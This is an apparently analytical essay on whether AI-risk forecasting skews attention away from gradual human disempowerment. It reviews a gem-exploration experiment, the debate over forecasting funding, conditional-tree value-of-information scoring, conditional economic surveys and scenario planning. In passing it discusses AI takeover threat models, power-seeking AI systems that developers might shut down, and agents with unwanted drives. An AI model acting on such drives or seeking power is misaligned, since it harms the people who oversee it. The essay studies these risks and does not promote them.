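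In December 2024 the researchers had 180 people play a version of this game online in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in rising order of value. Revealing a ruby at the start cut the group's earnings by about 5 per cent compared with revealing nothing. It also reduced the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond, it reduced the chance of finding it by 56 per cent. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

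The researchers then looked for the same pattern in four decades of publications on the genes behind thousands of diseases. They compared diseases whose best candidate gene found by 2000 was middling with diseases whose best candidate was poor. Those with a middling candidate were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough afterwards, and on average the breakthrough came 2.8 years later. A simpler regression in the same paper gives 11 points and 1.7 years.

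One of their examples is Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, had a similar number of publications, but early work turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

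Some diseases may be harder than others, whatever the early results. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues relied on scientists' tendency to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice, which are cheaper to study. Whether these genes turn out to be middling for a given disease is largely luck. Diseases for which they were middling still had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays.

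Competition weakened the effect. A middling lead cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but made no significant difference among the quarter with the most. In the laboratory game, the effect shrank when a mountain paid nothing once more than three players had chosen it, and disappeared when only one player could profit.

### From gems to risks

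Part of this applies to AI risk. A foundation that funds early work on gradual disempowerment will probably pay for a dead end, while every other foundation can read the results for free. Each foundation may therefore reasonably prefer to fund work on a danger that others have already studied, such as engineered pandemics. The model also doesn't assume that grantmakers are overly impressed by percentages, which makes it more believable than an explanation that depends on careless reading.

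But the value of a gem is what the player earns by choosing it, whereas a funder can't judge the benefit of choosing a risk from its probability alone. That benefit depends on the size of the danger, whether anybody can reduce it and how many people are already trying. A 5 per cent risk with no known remedy may be a worse use of money than a 1 per cent risk with a cheap one.

A published estimate can also turn people's attention away from the risk it covers. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent for extinction from AI might treat sudden extinction as a low priority and look for other dangers, including slow ones. In that case, the focus on forecasting sudden catastrophes would bring more attention to gradual disempowerment.

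Exploration also helps only if it produces an answer. In the game, players learn exactly what a project is worth after one round, but several years of research on gradual disempowerment might leave people as divided as before. That possibility makes the research less attractive to any one funder and weakens the claim that the whole group would gain if somebody paid for it.

The number of players matters too. One person who controlled all five choices would weigh the full gain of 3 against the loss of 1.8 and explore. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes many grants at once and is closer to that position than a single geneticist. Among researchers, competition for credit should push at least a few into an empty field.

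Finally, the model can't show whether work on sudden takeover is the most valuable option. If it is, information that draws everybody towards it benefits the whole group, as revealing the diamond does in the model.

### Does anybody act on the forecasts?

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argued that AI forecasts and similar ones have changed very little. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He says he can point to results from other causes, such as hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria and AI laws that passed or nearly did, but he knows of hardly any forecast that demonstrably improved a decision. He thinks donors keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of the movement's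 culture.

Abramovitch's total is rough. He had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among the groups that received millions, but he accepted a correction from someone at the centre, who said that most of its income came from clients.

The main reply came from Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who first declared his interest. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to add as their models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential. He also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and in newspapers, but admitted that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had long hoped.

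Outsiders can't check the confidential cases, and "informed" could mean anything from reversing a decision to being cited in a footnote. Even if Rosenberg's account is right, it doesn't follow that the forecasts shifted anyone's priorities towards sudden risks. AI companies and regulators were already worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which is presumably why they wanted forecasts about them. Someone who later notices that the risks with forecasts also have funding could easily mistake the forecasts for the cause of the funding.

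Commenters offered one example of a forecast that may have redirected money, but it concerned animals. A commenter who defended some forecasting grants said that work on the difficulty of growing meat from cells had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars, because donors had good alternatives, such as campaigns against cages. Critics of AI forecasting fear this kind of shift, although this forecast discouraged spending on its own subject.

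Government officials seem to be a difficult audience for forecasts. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* is by the Swift Centre's executive director, who used to work at the UK Treasury and dealt with ministers who couldn't read a graph. The essay predicts that if an adviser put a bare percentage in a minister's briefing, the private office or a senior official would probably send it back as too technical. When the director asked dozens of policy officials about large forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Britain closed its internal forecasting market, as did the US intelligence community.

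The same organisation nevertheless told Abramovitch that it was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. The two accounts are compatible if clients want help with reasoning more than they want probabilities. A superforecaster on the staff of Founders Pledge, a charity that has made several forecasting grants, says much the same, and knows of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63. Almost everyone they interviewed about a recent grant to a security think tank valued the work of choosing useful questions and finding out exactly where people disagreed, and regarded good forecasts as a by-product.

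Others who know the field are also unsure how much influence forecasting has. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* describes judgemental forecasting, outside gambling, as a niche activity with little connection to most decisions. In a LessWrong comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey wrote that the survey's impact was unclear. They ran it again in 2026 because it seemed at least slightly useful and took only 18 hours to set up.

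If decision-makers mostly ignore forecasts, forecasts can't have distorted their priorities much. But the choice of questions could still skew them. If an institution benefits more from the discussion than from the final percentage, a workshop that spends two days on engineered pandemics and none on the tax base shapes what its participants think about, whatever number they settle on.

Forecasts may also skew priorities through career choices. Rosenberg notes that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, relies on forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in three years has a reason to work on dangers that could arise by then. If that pushes people away from slow risks, the cause is a forecast about capabilities rather than about catastrophes. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have changed their plans because of such forecasts.

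Funders have become more cautious about forecasting. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's post. The fund stopped operating on 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes. A month earlier, Coefficient Giving had updated its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting to warn applicants to expect fewer awards than originally announced.

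### What the 2022 tournament helped to pay for

The easiest of Rosenberg's examples to check is a set of grants worth $25 million. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for new benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Rosenberg says the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired the invitation, which does cite the tournament.

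The tournament's participants broadly agreed on how fast AI systems would improve on existing benchmarks, but that agreement did little to settle their dispute about the danger. Open Philanthropy concluded that the existing tests could not resolve the debate, so it paid for harder ones built from the sort of work people do in real jobs. The tournament's extinction probabilities did not prompt this decision. According to the invitation, Open Philanthropy's belief that AI agents might soon be very powerful came from largely informal discussions with AI researchers.

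The $25 million therefore went to measuring capabilities, which are also the most common subject on public forecasting platforms. The organisers ruled out projects that would study or forecast the broader effects of language models on the world, and gave the tournament as an example of what they would not fund. A proposal to track how much say people have over their institutions would have been ineligible for the same reason. This does look like streetlight bias, but it favours questions about AI's abilities rather than questions about disasters.

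A single call for proposals is limited evidence of skewed priorities, because any call has to exclude something. The organisers also wanted to know whether AI agents could replace people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market, and they listed this alongside the ability to kill thousands of people or destroy billions of dollars in value. Replacement on that scale is the first step towards gradual disempowerment, so the new benchmarks could provide warning of slow risks as well as sudden ones.

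Some money also goes to the diffuse effects of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving programme on AI and global health and wellbeing, with an expected budget of $10–30 million. The programme funds research and policy work on benefits and risks, especially for people in poorer countries, but not the development of new AI tools for specific health problems. It is not about loss of human influence, but it suggests that Coefficient Giving does not limit its funding to risks with a headline probability.

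### Other reasons for the neglect

Many people who know the argument for gradual disempowerment don't believe it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of research projects that a co-author of the original paper wrote as a follow-up, includes the most prominent objections. People might keep pace with AI systems by investing alongside them, much as small savers buy index funds. AI systems that do what we want could help us fix the problem. The economy might grow so fast that humans end up better off with a smaller share of it. Another objection, which bears directly on priorities, is that society will work on the problem anyway because everybody would have a stake in keeping human influence, so scarce money should go to dangers that lack such a natural constituency.

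One commenter on the list had written a separate post on how to reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, but still could not form a picture of it that both made sense and matched the paper. An official-looking probability would not have cleared up that confusion. Readers who can't tell what a forecast is about have little reason to move money because of it.

It is also hard to say what a funder should fund. Biological weapons have fairly concrete options, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The co-author lists plenty of projects, but many are attempts to work out the goal, including what a good and feasible future would look like and what influence people would have in it. Some remedies make other dangers worse. Putting all advanced AI development into one nationalised laboratory would probably ease competition between companies, but it might make a coup easier. The co-author considers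 red tape crucial in the short term but "basically doomed" in the long term. The most ambitious item, a theory of how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with the people in it, may have to wait until AI systems can help write it.

The list also includes measurement. The co-author wants somebody to find indicators of disempowerment, work out how to forecast them and allow for whatever matters but can't be measured. It is the project the co-author most wishes to do personally and is "making no effort to actually do". This gives the critics some support, because a lack of indicators can hold back both estimates and remedies. Without an indicator, a government can't tell whether a policy has worked. But it also suggests that publishing one probability would achieve little by itself. A grantmaker could accept a 10 per cent estimate, find it alarming and still have few proposals to fund.

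Kulveit suspects that discomfort plays a part. In his essay on shell games and flinches, he describes thoughtful people who readily discuss other AI risks but avoid the core of gradual disempowerment. Some play a shell game, saying that the state will protect people from the economy and then, when he asks about the state, that culture or voters will protect people from it. Others flinch, following the argument almost to its end and then stopping. He has had many such conversations, so the pattern may be real, but his evidence is his own recollection of people who disagreed with him. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether someone stopped out of discomfort or because they noticed a flaw in the argument.

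Governments may neglect slow harms because they want proof before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically. It compares the present debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. A slow loss of influence would be an obvious example of a neglected risk, since clear proof might arrive only after people had lost the means to respond. This neglect would occur even if no forecasting platform existed, and forecasts might reduce it a little by giving officials something to act on before the proof arrives.

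Some people may prioritize sudden takeover because they expect it soon. In its 2023 invitation, Coefficient Giving noted that some experts expected AI agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. It added that if those experts are right, such agents could probably cause catastrophic harm, on human instructions or because they had developed unwanted drives in training.

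Someone who expects machines to seize control within a few years can take gradual disempowerment seriously and still leave it for later, since a process that needs decades won't matter much if the takeover comes first. Davidson's argument that slow problems leave time for repair also supports leaving it for later. Both views depend on judgements about timing that could be wrong, but people can hold them without having read any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

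## Conditional questions as a way to reach slow outcomes

A conditional question is about how likely one thing is if another happens. Question writers could use it to study gradual disempowerment in two ways. They can name an event in the next few years, such as AI systems stopping people from voting, and have forecasters say how much it would change their view of the distant future. Or they can pick something measurable, such as the share of adults in the labour force, and have forecasters predict it for a world where AI improves slowly and again for one where it improves fast. With the first method, it is easy to check whether the event has happened but perhaps impossible to check the distant outcome. With the second, the outcome is a published statistic, but what counts as fast is vague.

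### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

The *Conditional Trees* study, which produced the "administrative disempowerment" question CX30, tested whether near-term events could help predict a distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute began with the distant event, asking as its ultimate question whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then suggested indicators, meaning events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot. They usually named one indicator each for around 2030, 2050 and 2070. They chose each later event on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, which gives the tree its branches. The Institute promised $1,000 to anybody whose interview led to one of the most valuable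 questions.

Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters made snap judgements on them, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgements, along with rankings from five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 interview questions and ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts did the same for a few randomly chosen questions. The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and the experts put it at 16.8 per cent.

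### Value of information

A question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast on the ultimate question. It depends on the size of the change and on how likely the event is. If U is the ultimate outcome and C is the nearer event, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

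D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

It is zero if the forecaster doesn't change their mind, and it grows as the two probabilities move apart.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and some warning event a 20 per cent chance. If the event happens, they will raise their extinction estimate to 15 per cent, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 2.5 per cent. The average of the two revised estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, has to equal the original estimate, and it does, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

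If the event happens: 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.16479 − 0.09454 = 0.07025

If it does not: 0.025 × ln(0.025/0.05) + 0.975 × ln(0.975/0.95) = −0.01733 + 0.02533 = 0.00800

VOI = 0.2 × 0.07025 + 0.8 × 0.00800 = 0.02045

That number means little by itself, so the Institute divides it by the most that this forecaster could possibly learn, which is the value of being told whether extinction will happen:

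0.05 × ln(1/0.05) + 0.95 × ln(1/0.95) = 0.19852

The result is 0.02045 ÷ 0.19852, or 10.3 per cent. On average, learning whether the warning event happened would remove about a tenth of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

The formula gives low scores to unlikely events. If the same forecaster gave an event a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would score only 0.4 per cent even if it would raise their estimate of extinction from 5 to 50 per cent. So the measure does not inherently favour dramatic disasters, and a dull but probable change can easily score higher.

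### How informative the questions were

Interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025; if there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in forty). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = .10). The table gives some of the Forecasting Research Institute's scores as percentages of the maximum.

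| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
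| High AI investment, poor signs on safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned general AI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Social institutions decline | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| Platform question: AI passes a Turing test set by a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Platform question: AI reaches parity with humans | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The comparison favours the interview questions. Most of the 13 had done well in the quick round, in some cases with the same eight superforecasters, whereas the platform questions were chosen only for their popularity. The researchers also included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly. One of these, on AI systems that buy goods by themselves, scored 0.02 per cent with the superforecasters, below most of the platform questions. Some of the ninefold advantage therefore probably came from the filtering, which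 anybody could also apply to Metaculus questions. The Institute points out that platforms aren't trying to find informative questions.

Even the good questions resolve little uncertainty on their own. The average interview question for 2030 would remove about 1.2 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty. Several questions together can be more informative. Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of outcomes for four of the best questions, including CX30. Their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

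The experts found the later questions much more informative, with an average score of 5.9 per cent for 2050–2070 against 0.63 per cent for 2030. But later questions give less warning. The experts' favourite question, on whether aligned general AI exists, resolves in 2070, when it may be too late to act on the answer.

### One respondent and a very small number

CX30's score of 3.55 per cent comes mostly from one superforecaster. This person gave the event only a 0.5 per cent chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 25 per cent of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters averaged about half a per cent.

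Nobody has much practice at distinguishing a 10 per cent chance of extinction from a 5 per cent chance in a scenario they consider only 1-in-200 likely. But if the same person had answered 5 instead of 10, their score would have dropped from 25 to about 10 per cent, and CX30's average to about 1.6 per cent, roughly level with the question on deep-learning revenue. The Institute defends using the average because one unusual answer in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but the ranking is still not very reliable, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

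The starting probabilities also changed between surveys. The superforecasters' average for extinction was 0.25 per cent in the main survey in July 2023. It was 0.94 per cent in the survey on combinations the following year, though only two of the seven respondents had changed their estimates, one of them from 1 to 4.2 per cent.

The public version of the exercise is even less reliable. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events…*, a market on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people this century, has had very little trading. At one point its prices implied a 34 per cent chance of near-extinction if CX30's event happens and 8 per cent if it doesn't. The other pairs of prices can't plausibly all be right, because the overall risk has to lie between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't. The pair on shutting down a power-seeking system implies an overall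 risk between 13 and 45 per cent, while the pair on deep-learning revenue implies one between 5 and 13. Both can hold only if the risk is exactly 13 per cent and it is certain that the revenue will keep doubling and that no developer will ever shut down such a system.

### Extinction was the target

The scores in the table pose a more basic problem for anybody interested in slow harms, because they all measure how informative a question is about extinction. The method can find good questions only for an ultimate question already chosen, so if organisers choose a sudden or deadly outcome, the indicators will tend to concern such outcomes too.

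The question on declining social institutions shows how much this matters. It resolves positively if at least one of three things happens by 2050: the richest 1 per cent of Americans cut the share they give to charity by 40 per cent, the United States or the EU drops ten points on an international corruption index, or the share of countries or people under autocracy rises by 40 per cent. The superforecasters gave this a 31 per cent chance and the experts 43 per cent, but neither group thought it would make extinction more likely, and it scored about a quarter of a per cent with both. It might still be one of the best questions in the set as a sign of gradual disempowerment.

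Suppose someone puts the chance of gradual disempowerment this century at 10 per cent and the chance of this institutional decline at 30 per cent, and would raise the first estimate to 20 per cent if the decline happened. The 30 per cent is close to the superforecasters' own figure, but the 10 and 20 per cent are invented. The person's estimate without the decline would have to be 5.7 per cent. The formula then gives the question 6.7 per cent of the maximum, slightly more than the superforecasters' top question scored on extinction. The question on engineered pathogens would probably lose most of its value.

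Changing the target would also mean changing the interviews. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more probable ones, and admitted that their technique may have encouraged this. Most of the experts came from AI safety, AI governance or machine learning. A study of disempowerment would need more people who know about tax, elections, labour markets and the media.

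The original 75 questions include several about slow loss that never reached the longer survey. One resolves positively if at least 2 per cent of Americans strongly agree both that they rely on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision and that the AI knows what is best for them. Another resolves positively if most people in the three largest economies think that one AI system holds more power over world affairs than the richest country's government does. A third combines explosive economic growth with a collapse in Europeans' reported well-being. Without writing any new questions, somebody could ask forecasters how much each of these outcomes would change their estimate of disempowerment.

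### Why the target needn't resolve

The formula can be applied to gradual disempowerment even if nobody can resolve a question on it. Its only inputs are the forecaster's current probability for the ultimate question, the probability of the nearer event, and the two probabilities the forecaster would move to if that event did or did not happen. Extinction by 2100 has clear resolution criteria, but the Institute did not use them in the scoring, since it calculated every value decades before the deadline.

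Only the indicators need proper resolution criteria. Forecasters could judge for themselves what counts as disempowerment in the ultimate question, as participants in the adversarial collaboration did for AI displacing humans. Their definitions can differ because each person's score depends only on that person's own beliefs. If two forecasters mean different things by "influence", they will find different indicators informative, and the researchers could report both lists.

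As a partial check, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests going back to the participants as questions resolve, from 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. If someone expected an event to raise their forecast from 10 to 20 per cent and it only raises it to 11, the event was less informative than they had thought. This tests how well forecasters predict their own changes of mind, but it can't show whether 20 per cent was the right probability.

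Even this check is easier to dodge when the target is vague. If wages collapse in 2035 and people live comfortably on dividends, a forecaster who had called a wage collapse a strong sign of disempowerment might decide that wages were never what they meant by influence. They might be right to reconsider, or they might just have got used to the change, which is one way gradual disempowerment could go unnoticed. Each participant should therefore write down what they mean at the start and keep to it. Extinction has an agreed definition, so it doesn't need this step and remains the easier target even when nobody scores the outcome.

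### The same statistic in two futures

Researchers can avoid the undefined target by asking about ordinary statistics under different assumptions about AI. In the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the same outcomes for two futures: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

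The simplest case is cybercrime. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, compared with $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Rapid progress substantially raises the forecast losses, but both forecasts imply slower growth than the recent trend. Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts imply growth up to 2031 of about 22 per cent a year if progress is rapid and about 14 per cent if it is slow. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

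The question on authoritarianism is closer to human influence. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would also be classed as authoritarian by then, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three would. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states thought AI would give governments better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

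A one-in-four chance of losing two large democracies within 14 years is alarming, but it isn't clear how much of that risk comes from AI. The unconditional forecast is a median of two, which is compatible with a sizeable chance of four, so the fair comparison is with the chance of four or more if progress is slow. The index would also miss part of gradual disempowerment, because a country could keep holding free elections while its elected leaders left more and more decisions to machines.

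In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to the American economy, surveying economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In their slow scenario for 2030, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance.

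With no scenario specified, the median respondent in each group expected labour-force participation to fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain. In the rapid scenario, economists expected it to fall from 62 per cent of adults to 55 per cent by 2050. About half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050.

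These forecasts partly support both sides of the debate over gradual disempowerment. Economists who assumed that machines would surpass people at most tasks by 2030 still expected labor force participation twenty years later to be nearly nine-tenths of today's rate. If they are right, the economy will need people for much longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely firms adopt it, and the economists allowed for delays in adoption. The wealth forecast seems closer to Tom Davidson's expectation that a small group of humans will end up with most of the power. Karger and colleagues point out that both figures have precedents. Participation was about that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and wealth was about that concentrated before the Second World War.

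The design also helped to show why economists disagreed about 2050. Most of the variation in their forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Finding out in 2030 which scenario had come true would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. That fits the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, in which near-term questions closed only about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

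### Forecasts that nobody will ever score

A forecast on a conditional question can be scored only if the condition comes true. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022) is an extreme case. It divides the years from 2022 to 2099 into five periods, and forecasters estimate the existential risk for each, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) first arrives in that period. AGI can first arrive in only one period, so at least four of the five forecasts will never be scored. The first period ended in December 2024 without AGI. If AGI arrives in one of the others, the forecast for that period won't be scored until January 2125.

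The cybercrime forecasts have the same problem on a shorter timescale. If progress is rapid, the FBI's figure for 2031 can test the $70 billion forecast but not the $46 billion one. If progress is moderate, it can test neither. It cannot test the 52 per cent difference between them, which a policymaker would most like to know, because only one rate of progress will occur.

Someone will also have to decide which scenario came true. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be quick in some areas and slow in others, and had them choose the scenario that fitted best overall. By 2030, AI might be writing prizewinning novels while robots still struggle with dishwashers. Forecasters whose accuracy depended on whether that counted as rapid progress would have good reason to argue about it. The condition is therefore vague, as disempowerment was, but less so because most of the individual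 abilities are easy to test.

### A condition is not a cause

In the first row of the cybercrime table, the experts expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress turns out to be rapid by 2030. What AI can do in 2030 can't affect crime in 2026, so the experts presumably reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable criminals. The difference between two conditional forecasts always mixes the effect of the condition with the effects of whatever else tends to come with it.

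*Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, explains how conditional markets can mislead decision-makers. Futarchy is a proposal to make policy by betting. Tesla's board, for example, could run one market on the share price if it fires Elon Musk and another on the price if it keeps him. It would choose the option with the higher price and cancel the bets in the other market. But suppose traders think Musk is a slightly bad chief executive and have heard a rumour that the chair wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may wreck the company to destroy his wealth. The price would then be lower in the market where she fires him, even though firing him would by itself help.

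Conditional markets give P(A|B), the probability of A if we observe B, but a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if we bring B about. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little.

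Letting the market make the decision doesn't fix this. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. Only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and each of its contracts pays a dollar if it lands heads. Contracts on the other coin are refunded. You're sure that coin A has a 60 per cent chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but you should pay more for coin B. If other traders find out that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall and you'll get your money back. If they find out that it always lands heads, it will be flipped and you'll win.

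Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, considers the flaw minor. In the Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the two probabilities differ only when the decision-maker knows something that the prices don't reflect. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on the same blog, he proposes letting insiders trade and announcing clearly in advance when the decision will be made. He also suggests making some decisions at random, which would be very effective but expensive. Dynomight replies that these are extra assumptions, and that without them the prices are more like observational statistics, which are useful but should be read sceptically.

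For early warning, it hardly matters whether an indicator causes the outcome or only helps predict it. A falling barometer is worth watching although it doesn't cause storms, and the conditional trees method never required indicators to be causes. If AI systems locked millions of people out of their bank accounts, forecasters might worry more about other risks because the event would show that governments were careless and the software was powerful. But banning AI from banks wouldn't necessarily make people much safer.

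Hanson's remedies suit particular policies better than AI progress, because no single decision-maker sets the speed of AI progress and nobody can assign it at random. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how six policies would affect growth and labour-force participation, both with and without rapid progress, which at least gets them to think about causes. We can't score those answers by watching one country, because it either adopts a policy or doesn't. Hanson notes that it is much easier to cancel a planned change at random than to impose an unplanned one. A government about to let software decide welfare claims could hold it back in a few randomly chosen districts and compare how often people there and elsewhere got bad decisions overturned.

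## Scenarios broken down into measurable questions

A scenario is a story about one way the future could go. It can explain how people who lose their jobs might also lose their influence over the government, whereas a forecast of how far employment will fall if AI improves quickly gives only a percentage. Scenarios also show how small changes combine and suggest what to watch, which is particularly useful for gradual disempowerment because no single step toward it has to look like a disaster.

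Scenario planning grew out of American preparations for nuclear war. After the Second World War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had set up, tried to calculate the best nuclear strategy. In its first attempt, RAND left out so many variables that it recommended a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers with no bombs on board, to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began writing imaginary case histories instead, because there were no real ones.

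Planners now often pick two major uncertainties and write a story for each of the four combinations of their extremes. They can also work backwards from an imagined future to ask what must have produced it. If the government in that future ignores its citizens, they have to explain how taxes, elections and the courts affected one another. A forecaster, however, can answer a separate question about each without connecting them.

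### The price of detail

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. A war between the United States and China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait can't be more likely than a war between them that starts for any reason, because the second category includes the first. People may still think the more detailed scenario is more likely.

Suppose a story about 2040 has three steps, with these invented probabilities:

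- AI replaces most office workers: 80 per cent.
- If so, governments come to depend mainly on taxes on AI companies: 70 per cent.
- If both of those happen, the companies use this dependence to escape public control: 60 per cent.

The first step has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance of the first two is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent, and the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6 per cent. Each step is more likely than not, given the ones before it, but the whole story is about twice as likely to be wrong as right. The full story may still persuade more readers than the first step alone, because it explains why the job losses matter.

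However, the story's ending can be likely even if the story itself is improbable. Companies might escape public control in many other ways, and a planner who prepares only for the one described would miss the others.

### Joining stories to forecasts

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed combining scenarios with forecasting. A set of scenarios can leave decision-makers with too many futures to prepare for. A forecast can be too narrow, since it may give exact odds on a skirmish at sea without indicating whether China will threaten American interests over the next few decades.

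Their solution is the question cluster, a group of resolvable questions that together stand for one larger question. They took four futures for China in 2050 from a RAND report, from "triumphant" to "imploding", and suggested short-term signs of the triumphant one. Would China control a particular Taiwanese-held island by the end of 2020? Would its economy grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023? When would its state broadcaster have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America? No single answer would settle the matter, but several forecasts moving the same way would be a reason to reconsider. (China didn't take the island, and its economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023.)

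Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres. But people who have imagined a future tend to see evidence for it, and they are often poor judges of which events matter. A statistical study of nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they reported. Precise questions leave less room for reading the evidence wishfully. Forecasts can also shift before any of the events happens, so a cluster of questions may give an earlier warning than a list of signs.

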